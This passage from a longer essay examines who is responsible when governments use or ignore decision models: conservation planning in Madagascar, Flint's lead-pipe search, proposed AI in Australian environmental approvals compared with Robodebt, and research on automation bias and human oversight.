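The team also tested CAPTAIN on real maps of 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar. The budget was enough to protect at most a tenth of the island, and the goal was to protect at least 10% of every species' range. CAPTAIN met this goal in 68% of its runs, while Marxan, the most widely used conventional program, met it in at most 2%. Marxan normally looks for the cheapest way to meet a target, and CAPTAIN's developers adapted it to a fixed budget for the comparison, so an independent group should repeat the test. CAPTAIN had also been trained only on simulated landscapes, and Silvestro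 and colleagues say it might be better to train a version specifically for Madagascar.

The Madagascar test set the cost of protecting a square of land in proportion to how much people had already disturbed it. This doesn't measure what they would lose if the land became a reserve. A family's firewood gathering in a nearly intact forest would add little to the cost, so the program would tend to treat that forest as cheap to protect. The developers write that AI "should not replace human judgment" and that people's many relationships with nature should count in the final decision. They have since proposed training CAPTAIN with human feedback, which might bring some of those relationships into the reward if the right people are asked.

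As with the fishery, there is little sign that a government has used CAPTAIN to draw a boundary. *Sounding the alarm in time to save endangered species* (2023) reported that Silvestro was talking to institutions and companies about an early warning system for threatened species. If an agency adopts CAPTAIN, it will have less room for error than a fishery manager, who can correct a mistake by cutting next year's quota. A forest that the program leaves out may be gone before the next survey, so the agency should ask about firewood before training starts.

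## The lead pipe search in Flint, Michigan

The city of Flint, Michigan, used a machine-learning model to look for lead pipes in 2016 and 2017. In 2018 the city and its new contractor stopped following the model, and crews found far fewer lead pipes. The model's advice was mostly good, so the question of responsibility in this case concerns the people who didn't follow it.

### The water and the records

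In April 2014, Flint's state-appointed emergency manager switched the city's water supply from Detroit's system to the Flint River to save money. Officials failed to treat the river water properly, so it corroded the pipes and lead got into the drinking water. The city went back to Detroit's water after 18 months, according to WVPE's *End of the Line* (2026), but by then the pipes had lost their protective coating.

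Much of the lead came from service lines, the pipes that connect each building to the water main. Flint had to replace those that contained lead or galvanised steel, but it didn't know where they were. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki et al., 2018) describes more than 100,000 handwritten index cards that officials found in the water department's basement, and a set of old annotated maps. Some entries read "Copper/?". Of 1,489 homes that the records listed as copper and that were later checked, only 1,115 had copper all the way from the main to the house. Of 84 homes listed as lead, 24 had only copper.

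### How the model chose where to dig

Jacob Abernethy, a computer scientist, and Eric Schwartz of the University of Michigan began working with the city in the summer of 2016. Crews had dug up the lines at only 36 homes by then, and 33 of those had hazardous pipes. The city had picked these homes because they seemed at high risk, so a model trained only on them would overestimate how common hazardous pipes were elsewhere.

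The team's method, ActiveRemediation, repeats a cycle:

1. A program that combines many small decision trees estimates the probability that a home's line is hazardous. The home's age, value and location are the most useful clues, and even the bad city records help a little.
2. A second statistical layer adjusts for the neighbourhood. If a voting precinct has had few digs, it pulls the estimate towards the city average, so that a handful of results doesn't count for too much.
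3. Crews inspect some homes with a hydrovac, a truck that loosens soil with a water jet and sucks it out, leaving a small hole. The method favours homes about which the model is unsure, because digging where lead is almost certain teaches it little.
4. Other crews excavate and replace the lines at the homes with the highest probabilities.
5. The results go back into the model, which produces new estimates.

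A hydrovac inspection cost about $250, while a full excavation that found only copper cost $2,500. Leaving aside the 20–25% of hydrovac attempts that failed, usually because of pavement, it pays to send the truck first when:

(chance of copper) × 2,500 > 250

So a hydrovac saves money wherever the chance of copper is above 10%.

Abernethy and colleagues report that the model correctly classified 91.6% of 1,606 homes it hadn't trained on and identified 97% of the hazardous lines. They estimate that their full method would have reduced needless replacement visits from 18.8% to 2%. The city never used the full method because the model had more influence on inspections than on replacements, which were politically harder to direct. Some of the credit for the 2017 results therefore belongs to Michael McDaniel, the retired general who ran the replacement programme, and his small staff.

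The researchers also greatly overestimated the number of lines that needed replacing. In late 2016 they put it between 20,600 and 37,100, but the final count was about 13,000. Their later estimates were much better. The University of Michigan's *Getting the Lead Out* reports that the model estimated about 40% of the city's lines needed replacing, while historical records suggested 10–20%. The final share was 41%.

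### What changed in 2018

*How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (Route Fifty, 2019), reprinted from The Atlantic, gives the results before and after the change.

| Period | Homes dug | Hazardous lines found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2017 | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70.5% |
| 2018, to mid-December | 10,531 | 1,567 | 14.9% |

Some decline was inevitable, because crews had already worked in the areas with the most lead. But plenty of lead remained in places where crews were hardly digging. Between January and August 2018, crews dug at 163 homes in the Fifth Ward and found hazardous lines at 156. In the Second Ward, they dug at 1,220 homes and found them at 46. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) compares the model's predictions with the year's results by precinct. Crews dug most in the first three precincts in this table.

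| Precinct | Homes dug in 2018 | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 417 | 14% | 0% |
| 10 | 346 | 20% | 3% |
| 48 | 318 | 35% | 35% |
| 28 | 58 | 84% | 100% |
| 27 | 6 | 91% | 100% |
| 31 | 0 | 93% | – |

Webb and his co-authors built the model, so they have a stake in the comparison, but the counts come from public excavation data. The model's percentages were sometimes far off, but it ranked the precincts well, which was what the city needed.

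The officials and the contractor gave several reasons for abandoning the model. The city's $5 million contract with AECOM, a large engineering firm, was not signed until 28 December 2017, nearly three months late, so there was no handover from McDaniel's team. Schwartz stated in a court declaration that he emailed AECOM's project manager, Alan Wong, five times between January and May 2018 and got no answer. Wong said his firm had only a "heat map" of the city, but Schwartz said his team had offered a probability for every address.

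The mayor, Karen Weaver, also asked for work in every ward. Wong said that the administration didn't want to explain to a councillor why there was none in their district. In the middle of the year, crews discovered that they had missed lead in some lines because the part visible through the small hydrovac holes looked like copper. The city stopped hydrovac digging on 22 June, according to a letter it sent to the state (Wheeler, 2018). It then switched to full trenches and decided to dig at every house in the chosen areas. Weaver said that residents had been complaining, "You did my neighbor's house and you didn't do mine."

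### What the needless digs cost

In 2018, crews found 1,567 hazardous lines, but another 8,964 digs found none. At the earlier success rate of 70.5%, crews would have found the same number of lines in about 2,220 digs, with only about 655 finding none. The difference of roughly 8,300 digs somewhat overstates the effect of ignoring the model, because lead was getting harder to find.

Webb and colleagues say contractors received $5,000 for replacing a line and $3,000 for a dig that didn't lead to a replacement. If *r* is the share of digs that find a hazardous line, the cost of each replacement is:

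5,000 + 3,000 × (1/*r* − 1)

This comes to about $6,300 at the earlier rate and about $22,200 at the 2018 rate. The 8,964 needless digs would have cost $26.9 million.

That is an upper estimate, because crews used the cheaper hydrovacs for part of the year. They had dug at 3,774 homes by August, so 6,757 digs came later, presumably all with trenches. Even if all of the year's finds were among those later digs, 5,190 trenches exposed only copper, at a cost of $15.6 million. The likely total is between these two figures. Most of the cost came from switching to trenches rather than from digging in the wrong places. With hydrovacs at $250 each, 8,964 inspections would have cost $2.2 million.

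Digging in the wrong places mainly caused delay. Schwartz estimated that between 4,964 and 6,119 homes still had hazardous lines after the 2018 season, so roughly 6,500 to 7,700 had them when it started. If crews had kept finding hazardous lines at the earlier rate, 10,531 digs would have found about 7,400. The rate would have fallen as the obvious homes ran out, but crews could probably have removed most of the remaining hazardous lines that year.

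Nobody has counted the harm from this delay. *Flint water enters 10th year of lead testing compliance*, a statement by Michigan's environment department (EGLE), reports that the city's water has met the federal lead standard since July 2016. The state had also supplied filters. Both would have reduced the danger, but a city can meet the standard while some homes still have high lead levels.

### The settlement and the end of the programme

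Residents and campaign groups, including the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), had sued over the water in 2016, and a settlement the next year required the city to replace the lines. In February 2019 the city agreed to go back to using the model, and the court amended the settlement in March. The city had to finish digging at about 4,000 homes listed by the model before it dug anywhere else. Webb and colleagues report that the share of successful digs then nearly returned to its earlier level.

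NRDC's *Settlement Agreement in Safe Water Lawsuit Amended to Improve Lead Pipe Removal* (2019) explains that the city planned to dig at all the remaining homes afterwards. Many of the needless digs of 2018 would therefore have happened later anyway, so part of the extra cost was money spent early.

The rest took much longer than planned. The pandemic delayed the work, the city missed several deadlines, and in March 2024 the court found it in contempt, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*. The state took over that year, and crews replaced the last lines the settlement covered in the summer of 2025. About 500 lines outside the settlement remained. WVPE reports that on 31 July 2026 the city inspected its last service line and disconnected the water at the last property whose owner had refused an inspection. By then, crews had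 dug at 31,930 addresses, replaced 11,600 lead lines, and cut and capped 1,380 more.

### Algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey report five experiments on why people turn down a model that does better than they do. In the first, 361 participants forecast how well business students would do, using details from their applications. Some participants first watched a statistical model make practice forecasts and saw how far off it was. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a human's. In the experiments about students, human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's, but people who had seen the model make mistakes were much less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human. People seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than the same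 mistakes by a model.

Later findings make the effect look less general. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same three researchers, reported that 32% of participants chose a model whose forecasts they had to accept unchanged, but 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten points. *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, found that people often prefer a model's advice if they haven't seen it fail. Participants guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph moved 45% of the way towards advice they thought came from an algorithm, and 30% of the way towards the same advice when they thought it came from people. National security professionals gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

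Flint doesn't fit the original experiments well. AECOM set the model aside months before the missed lead was discovered, and that error came from the hydrovac holes, not the model. The 2016 overestimate might have put people off the model, but none of the officials gave it as a reason. Later work by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti fits better. Over nine studies, they found in 2020 that people choose a method by its chance of giving a nearly perfect answer, even if it does worse on average. Weaver defended trenches because they gave "a 100 percent guarantee". Wong said that residents would never trust a computer model. Such distrust would hardly be an irrational bias, since officials had told residents for months that poisoned water was safe.

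### When ignorance is no excuse

AECOM and the mayor controlled where crews dug, so whether they are to blame depends mostly on the knowledge condition. People who ignore a good model are culpable only if they could have found out that it was good with an amount of effort that was reasonable given what was at stake.

In January 2018 AECOM had some excuse for doubting the model. It had received no handover, the researchers had badly overestimated the number of lines, and their main paper wasn't out yet. These were reasons to question the model, but Schwartz was writing to offer it, and AECOM could have tested it by sending hydrovacs to 50 homes at the top of the model's list and 50 from its own plan. At success rates of 80% and 15%, the first group would have turned up about 40 hazardous lines and the second seven or eight. The test would have cost about $25,000 on a $5 million contract, and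 since AECOM didn't try to settle its doubts this way, it can't plead ignorance.

By the summer nobody needed the model to see the problem. If 14% of the lines in precinct 8 had really been hazardous, as the model predicted, the chance of 30 empty digs in a row would have been:

0.86³⁰ ≈ 0.01

Crews dug 417 times in one precinct and found no lead pipes. Neighbouring homes tend to have similar pipes, so 30 digs without lead on one street wouldn't be enough to judge the whole precinct, but a few dozen spread across it would have been reason enough to move the crews.

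Weaver may not have known about the unanswered emails, and a mayor can reasonably leave statistics to engineers. But before she asked for digging in every ward, she should have found out how many lead pipes that would leave in the ground. The case has some features of the problem of many hands, because several people contributed to the delay, including whoever let the contract run three months late. It doesn't involve the kind of gap Matthias described, since the researchers had predicted the result precinct by precinct.

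The city had to answer for its choices about where to dig. The state said it would suspend payments, and the plaintiffs used the court case to demand an explanation. NRDC's lawyer complained that the city couldn't explain how it made those choices. The settlement, which was later amended, existed only because of the lawsuit.

### An equal share of the digging

Weaver's best defence is fairness. All of Flint's residents had drunk the same water, and those in outlying wards had paid for it too. McDaniel had also tried to balance efficiency with fairness by planning 600 replacements in each of ten zones. An official might reasonably accept a slower search to treat neighbourhoods equally.

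Giving each ward an equal share of the digs would not have given each an equal share of safer water. A dig ends the worry of a family with copper pipes, but it gets a family with lead pipes safer water. The model predicted that crews would find lead at about 80% of homes in the Fifth Ward, and crews found it at about 4% in the Second Ward. At those rates, every 100 digs moved from the Fifth Ward to the Second left about 76 more families waiting for a new pipe. The digs weren't shared equally anyway, since the Second Ward got more than seven times as many as the Fifth, where the need was greatest.

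The argument for digging across the whole city is stronger if it is about trust. Residents who had been lied to wanted someone to look at their pipe, and the city would have lost support for the whole programme if it had worked in only a few neighbourhoods. It could have largely met residents' demand for inspections by publishing a date for every home and sending hydrovacs around the outlying wards, while the trenching crews followed the model. Reserving some digs for fairness is defensible if officials say how many and explain the consequences of the delay.

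### A duty to follow the model

The 2019 amendment required officials to finish the model's list first, not just consider the model. Officials still have to consider how much harm lead would do in each home, because the model estimates only the chance that lead is there. Suppose one home has a 90% chance of lead and houses a single adult, while another has a 60% chance and houses a baby. If officials judge the harm to the baby to be twice as great, the baby's home comes first, because 2 × 0.6 is 1.2, which is more than 0.9. McDaniel's team had looked for homes with young children and people over 70. An elected official should decide how much weight to give these residents and be able to defend that decision.

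A better duty would be to follow the list unless someone records a reason for departing from it, and then to check the results. Weaver could still have sent crews to every ward, but she would have had to accept responsibility in writing for the 76 families. The experiments on adjustable forecasts suggest that officials would also be more willing to use a model if they could change it a little. Such changes would have to be limited, since a few favours for each councillor could bring back the pattern of 2018. But an official who never departs from the list risks the opposite error, automation bias.

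In 2020 the city refused to excavate in two neighbourhoods of mostly newer homes, arguing that lead was very unlikely there. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020) notes that the model predicted hazardous lines at 48 of the 180 addresses. The judge ordered the digs and held that the likelihood of finding lead affects only how soon the city must check a home. The ruling also made practical sense, because if the model missed 3% of hazardous lines across the city, as it did in testing, it would have wrongly cleared about 390 homes.

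## AI in government environmental approvals

Crews in Flint could check a doubtful prediction by digging a hole, but nobody can check a decision to approve a mine that way, because its effects take decades to appear and by then the forest may be gone. In March 2026 the Minerals Council of Australia, which represents mining companies, asked the federal government for 13 million Australian dollars for a three-year pilot of AI in these decisions. The pilot would fall under the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act (EPBC Act), which requires federal approval for projects likely to have a significant impact on threatened species, World Heritage sites or certain other protected things.

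The software would check applications, combine maps and compare risks, while officials would still make the decisions. Critics replied that it could become another "Robodebt", the automated welfare scheme that wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of Australians.

### The four tools

The Minerals Council of Australia's *Minerals Week 2026* (2026), a media release, lists the tools only briefly:

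- An interactive coach would help companies write their applications.
- A quality check would find errors before a company submits anything.
- A mapping tool would combine and track geographical data.
- A "risk comparison capability" would presumably set the risks of a new project beside those of other projects.

The Council expects the first tool to take 12 to 20 weeks and all four to take 6 to 12 months. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, has agreed to be the partner if the government approves the pilot. The Council says the AI would support human decisions and give regulators more time for the most complex and risky projects.

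The coach and the quality check raise fewer problems of responsibility, since the company is still responsible for what it submits. The risk comparison comes closest to the decision itself, because an assessor who learns that a project resembles forty approved projects has a reason to approve it before she has read anything about the site.

The argument for the pilot is that approvals take too long. The Council says that the average decision on a resources project took 2.3 years in 2019 and 3.8 years in 2025. It estimates that delaying every new mining project by 12 months would cost $51 billion in lost GDP, but that delay is hypothetical, and the figure doesn't show how much time the software would save. The Council estimates the long-term benefit of the pilot itself at "up to $1 billion".

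By contrast, Mining Magazine's *Federal Budget sharpens critical minerals focus* (2026) cites a government budget paper in which the share of EPBC decisions made on time rose from 78% in 2022–23 to 95% in 2025–26. Both sets of figures can be right, because the legal clock stops while officials wait for a company to send more information. If much of the delay comes from this waiting, a tool that improves applications would help more than one that speeds up officials' decisions.

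Who designs the tools also matters. The Minerals Council of Australia's *Pre-Budget Submission 2026-27* (2026) proposes that the Council, Amazon and the government work out together where AI would be most useful. The Council's members are the applicants, so the industry would help to build the system that officials use to judge its projects. The submission also proposes that the government move its funding from the Environmental Defenders Office, a legal centre that brings environmental cases, to Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander legal services. Those services might challenge a mine on behalf of Traditional Custodians, but it is less clear who would go to court to protect wildlife, such as cockatoos.

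### Funding and the reformed law

The May 2026 budget included $105.9 million over four years to improve environmental information and applicants' experience, partly through AI, according to Capital Brief's *Environmental reforms to get $500 million boost in bid to unlock housing* (2026). The Minerals Council of Australia's *Budget backs mining for national resilience* (2026) welcomed this as money for faster approvals using AI, but didn't mention the $13 million pilot or Amazon. The government appears to have accepted the Council's case for AI in approvals, but as of early October 2026 it doesn't seem to have announced funding for the pilot or Amazon.

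Parliament reformed the EPBC Act in November 2025. Under the reforms, a new National Environmental Protection Agency opened on 1 July 2026, and the minister has delegated almost all assessment and approval powers to its office holders (PV Tech, *Australia’s Clean Energy Investor Group calls for urgent EPBC Act implementation*, 2026). The main new tests for approving a project are due to take effect by 1 December 2026.

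A computer program probably couldn't lawfully approve a mine under these rules. The Parliamentary Library's *Environment Protection Reform Bill 2025* (2025) describes a power to delegate decisions to the agency's chief executive and staff. Its list of the bill's changes includes no power to delegate decisions to a program. The Library says the list isn't comprehensive, so the bill could still include such a power for minor steps.

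The wording of the tests also suggests that a person must make the decision. Mondaq's *A Comprehensive Guide To The New Reforms* explains that the minister must not approve a project unless "satisfied" that it will have no unacceptable impact. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a majority of the Full Federal Court held that a decision normally involves a mental process of reaching a conclusion, so a computer-generated letter from the tax office didn't count as one. Parliament can expressly allow computer programs to make decisions. Social security law, for instance, lets the head of the department use programs this way and treats the resulting decisions as the department head's own.

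Even when the law requires a human to make the decision, an official can still be satisfied by a page that software wrote and give the matter little thought.

The reforms may also give a simple checking tool more influence than its designers intended. Officials now commonly decide how to assess a project based on its complexity. According to Mondaq's (2026) summary of the government's consultation papers, this will instead depend on how much information is available. A company that supplies all the information at the start could get approval within 50 business days, except for a fossil fuel project. If officials came to rely on the quality check to judge whether an application was complete, the software would in effect determine which projects got the quick assessment, although it would have no legal power to make that decision.

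### The Biodiversity Council's objections

The Biodiversity Council, an expert group founded by 11 Australian universities, objects to automating environmental assessments but not to all use of AI. In its *Robodebt for the environment* (2026), Hugh Possingham of the University of Queensland says AI could speed up first drafts based on standard material.

Lis Ashby, who leads its policy work, says that the Act and the draft national standards are full of vague language and ministerial discretion. Vagueness already slows human assessors, and she expects it to cause more trouble for software. Clear rules would speed up decisions even without AI. The reforms introduce new rules, but these still leave a lot to judgement. For example, an impact on a World Heritage property is unacceptable if it is "significant" and causes loss, damage or alteration to the property's values, and a program can't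 measure significance the way it measures hectares.

Vague rules also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. An official who breaks a clear limit has plainly made a mistake, but if the limit is a matter of judgement, she can adopt the software draft's conclusion that the impact is acceptable without deciding for herself what the limit should be.

David Lindenmayer, an ecologist at the Australian National University, says there is too little data. He and his colleagues found that a third of Australia's threatened species had never been monitored, and that most of the others had poor or patchy records. Human assessors fill the gaps by phoning experts who hold unpublished data, and know to distrust a survey done before a bushfire.

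The Minerals Council also wants better data, but in its submission it asks for investment in "priority areas for future minerals development", which would leave much of the country as poorly surveyed as before. A standard the government is preparing may help more. According to *Federal environmental reform*, a guide by the law firm Allens, the standard would classify information as suitable, potentially suitable or unsuitable for a decision. Software could apply those labels and warn an assessor when a result showing no concerns relies on a survey from, say, 1998. A tool would be dangerous if it showed "no records found" both for areas where no cockatoos live and for areas nobody has surveyed.

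The Biodiversity Council also objects to the material AI tools would learn from. Possingham calls the past 20 years of approvals unsuitable because the Act has failed to protect the environment. This is a serious problem for a tool that learns which projects officials tend to approve, but less so for one that finds and copies out the conditions attached to an old permit, as a system in British Columbia does. Developers could also give a general language model the law and the new standards without training it on any approvals.

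Agencies would still have to test the software against correct answers. The Minerals Council's submission suggests using "low-risk, retrospective" sets of past decisions. Easy cases are a sensible place to start, but they would test the software where it is least likely to fail, and matching an official's past decision doesn't show that the decision was right. An agency could instead ask ecologists to revisit approved sites, then check whether the software would have predicted what they found.

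Lindenmayer also asks how AI would consult Indigenous Elders about cultural sites. The Minerals Council doesn't propose that it should, and in its submission it asks for secure funding for Prescribed Bodies Corporate, the organisations that manage native title for Indigenous groups. The more ordinary danger is relying on a quality check, which can confirm that an application has a section on consultation but not whether the company spoke to the right people or listened to them. The assessor has to find that out from those people. The government was still working on its national standard for First Nations engagement when it consulted on the other standards in the second half of 2026.

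Possingham also says that only people who could carry out an assessment themselves can recognise when an AI draft is wrong. If speed were the aim, he would write clearer rules and spend the $13 million on more assessors.

### What happened in Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments. It used no AI in the modern sense. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office mostly held yearly totals. The scheme divided a yearly total by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported.

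A simplified example shows the mistake. Suppose that a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above $100 that a person earns in a fortnight. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her yearly total is $26,000, so the calculation is:

Averaged income = 26,000 / 26 = $1,000 per fortnight

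Supposed overpayment = 13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $5,850

She owes nothing. The tax figure and the arithmetic are correct, but the average doesn't show what she earned while she was on the benefit.

Officers had used averaging before, but they normally looked at each case and tried to get fortnightly figures. From 2016 the department automated most of this work. It sent people letters asking them to explain the difference online, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier, and used the average if they didn't supply better evidence. At its peak, the scheme started about 20,000 reviews a week, roughly as many as officers had once done in a year.

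When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it. The government agreed in 2025 to pay a further $475 million in compensation.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She had little trouble finding people to hold responsible:

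- Scott Morrison, the social services minister when the scheme began and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. His department had advised that averaging would need a change in the law, and the proposal that went to cabinet said that it wouldn't. Morrison rejected the finding.
- Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, had known that the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. She later did nothing of substance when she learned of doubts about its legality.
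- Alan Tudge, as human services minister, had abused his power by using information about welfare recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

The Commission also criticised other ministers, officials and government lawyers. In 2018, for example, an outside law firm gave the social services department a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the department never had it finalised.

Judged by control and knowledge, Robodebt therefore left no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. Senior people controlled the scheme and either knew it was probably unlawful or had ample opportunity to find out. Proving this took a royal commission with the power to demand documents, which reported almost four years after the scheme ended.

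### How well the comparison fits

The Biodiversity Council warns of a failure in which computers make flawed decisions and people approve them without scrutiny. This describes the risk in environmental approvals better than it describes the Robodebt welfare scheme, where in most cases no officer checked the letter before it was sent. The Minerals Council's proposal keeps an official in the process, and a careful official could catch the kind of mistakes that Robodebt sent out.

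Environmental approvals also differ from Robodebt in scale. Officials decide far fewer cases, each with long documents, so a single fault couldn't produce hundreds of thousands of bad approvals. Lindenmayer, in *Robodebt for the environment*, an essay with the same title as the Council's release, describes the danger as errors "replicated at scale". Software that treated unsurveyed land as empty, for instance, would make that mistake for every mine in the region, whereas a dozen human assessors would probably make different mistakes.

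The comparison is strongest on the misuse of data. An accurate figure for someone's yearly income is poor evidence of what she earned in March. Likewise, a national map of where a species lives may be reliable for a region but almost useless for a particular valley. In both cases, someone has to notice that accurate data can't answer the question being asked.

The environmental case is worse in one respect, because mistakes are less likely to draw complaints. The victims of Robodebt had payslips, and many knew at once that the demand was wrong. They complained, told journalists and sued. A company that wins an approval through a mistake has no reason to complain, and the animals harmed by it can't complain. Conservation groups can challenge an approval in court, but only if they learn of the mistake, and clearing may already have begun by then. An agency that waited for complaints before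 looking for faults would therefore wait much longer than the welfare department did.

The Royal Commission recommended that when the government automates decisions, it should tell people so in plain language, give them a clear way to seek review, and publish the rules and algorithms so experts can examine them. Publishing the rules and algorithms seems the most useful of the three for environmental approvals, because it doesn't depend on a victim coming forward.

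### Automation bias in a reviewer

Both councils rely on a human reviewer, so it matters a great deal how well people review AI output. Automation bias can lead a reviewer to act on bad advice or to overlook something because the output omits it. An assessor is more exposed to the second error, because she can see a false statement in a draft but not a species that the draft leaves out.

Some of the clearest evidence that people defer to faulty AI advice comes from doctors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, although all of them had taken a course on using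 AI and were free to ignore the advice. The trial was small, but it suggests that a day of training may not be enough to prevent the same problem in a government agency.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how task design affected the way 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct each error they reported were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Paying them for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. The finding about corrections applies readily to a government office, where an assessor who disagrees with a draft has to rewrite it and explain the delay instead of simply signing it.

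In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people short reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant, without telling them which of its answers were wrong. In their first study, people were about 25 percentage points more accurate with the assistant than without it when its answers were right, and about 15 points less accurate when its answers were wrong.

Officials may be less gullible than this suggests. In three experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published in 2023, one of them with Dutch civil servants, people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. An environmental assessment also takes months and involves several people, while most experiments last less than an hour. The extra time doesn't help much, however, if the assessor spends it on the parts flagged in the draft.

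Some invented figures show what is at stake. Suppose that an assessor working alone overlooks a serious problem in 10% of the cases that contain one, and that the software overlooks it in 5%. If the two made their mistakes independently, both would miss it in:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of cases

But suppose that after reading a reassuring draft, the assessor overlooks 80% of the problems that the software missed. The rate becomes:

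0.05 × 0.80 = 4% of cases

This is eight times worse than the result of a simple calculation, but still better than the assessor alone. Automation bias is therefore not always a reason to reject the software. But for a species with hardly any records, the software might miss 30% of the problems. The software and assessor together would then miss 24%, and the agency would do better to rely on the assessor alone.

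An agency could find out which of these situations it is in by planting known errors in some drafts, as the medical researchers did, and counting how many its assessors catch. It could also have assessors write down what they think the main risks are before they open the draft. The public would learn more from either than from an assurance that a human reviews everything.

### Losing the ability to check

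Possingham's requirement, that reviewers be able to do the whole assessment themselves, gets harder to meet as the software does more of the work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found a possible loss of skill among experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. After the clinics introduced AI that highlights growths during a colonoscopy, the doctors' detection rate in procedures without the AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so a heavier workload or different patients may explain part of the fall.

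New assessors may never acquire the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar set of software tools, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a test afterwards, those who had the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things learned more than those who let it do the work.

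A workshop report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2025) records concern among people who prepare environmental reviews in the United States that losing experienced staff, partly through automation, could limit agencies' ability to evaluate AI tools. An agency could reduce this risk by having every assessor complete a few assessments a year without the software. The exercise would take up some of the time the software was supposed to save, so a manager with a backlog would be tempted to cancel it.

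The loss of skill also changes who is responsible. A reviewer who has never done an assessment from scratch can't fairly be blamed for missing what a draft leaves out. Ignorance doesn't excuse the managers who stopped training people to do assessments, because ecologists had warned them.

### The moral crumple zone

The person who signs an approval may be blamed for it even if they had little real control over the decision. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the human operator of a highly automated system may absorb the blame in a similar way, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it.

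One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that height, let the aircraft stall, and all 228 people on board died. Many accounts focused on the pilots' errors, but Elish draws attention to the automation that had left them out of practice and then returned control to them in an emergency.

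An assessor could end up in a similar position. Suppose she has a target of two files a week, a draft that reports no threatened species, and no budget for a site visit. She signs, the company clears the trees, and a local naturalist produces photographs of nesting cockatoos. The agency can truthfully say that a qualified officer reviewed the application, and the blame falls on her even though she had little chance of preventing the harm. This isn't a responsibility gap in the usual sense, because someone has been blamed.

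In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies demand, and that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty software while shifting responsibility to front-line staff. He proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should produce evidence that its form of oversight works and submit that evidence to public review. For the Australian pilot, that would mean testing the assessors together with the software, because testing the software alone can't show which errors the assessors would catch.

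People can also use Elish's idea to excuse too much. An assessor who suspected that the survey was out of date and had three weeks to check, but didn't make a telephone call, is to blame in the ordinary way. Her responsibility depends on whether she had the time, evidence, skill and authority to reject the software's draft. A manager can check some of this from the agency's records. If assessors have rejected none of the last 500 drafts, either the software is extraordinarily good or assessors can't realistically reject its drafts.

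The Robodebt Royal Commission traced decisions up to ministers and heads of departments, rather than concentrating on the staff who dealt with the public. An inquiry into a bad approval could do the same by asking who set the target of two files a week.

### American agencies

US agencies have gone further with AI than Australian ones. PermitAI, which the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is developing, searches earlier environmental reviews, helps draft new ones and sorts public comments. PNNL has also built a test of how well AI can draft sections of an environmental impact statement. PNNL (2026) reports promising results but says the systems still need human oversight.

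Using AI to sort public comments may deserve more scrutiny than using it to draft documents. The Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI is entering federal permitting* points out that comments are one of the few ways for communities and tribes to speak directly to the officials who decide. If the software puts 400 letters under "concerns about noise" and one of them reports a burial ground, an official who reads only the summary won't know about the burial ground.

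In June 2026 the Trump administration was spending US$14 million on AI permitting tools at three agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting* (2026). The tools are designed not to use AI's full reasoning abilities. In a separate order, the Interior Department envisages using AI more widely in its decisions, with a human in the loop. Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, a law firm's guide to the order, warns that the material behind a decision may contain errors and that a project's opponents may use an agency's reliance on AI against it in court. It advises companies to make sure that agencies document how they used AI. Such a record could also protect an assessor by showing what the AI draft contained and what she changed. Planning authorities in England and Wales face a related question about personal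 declarations of AI use.

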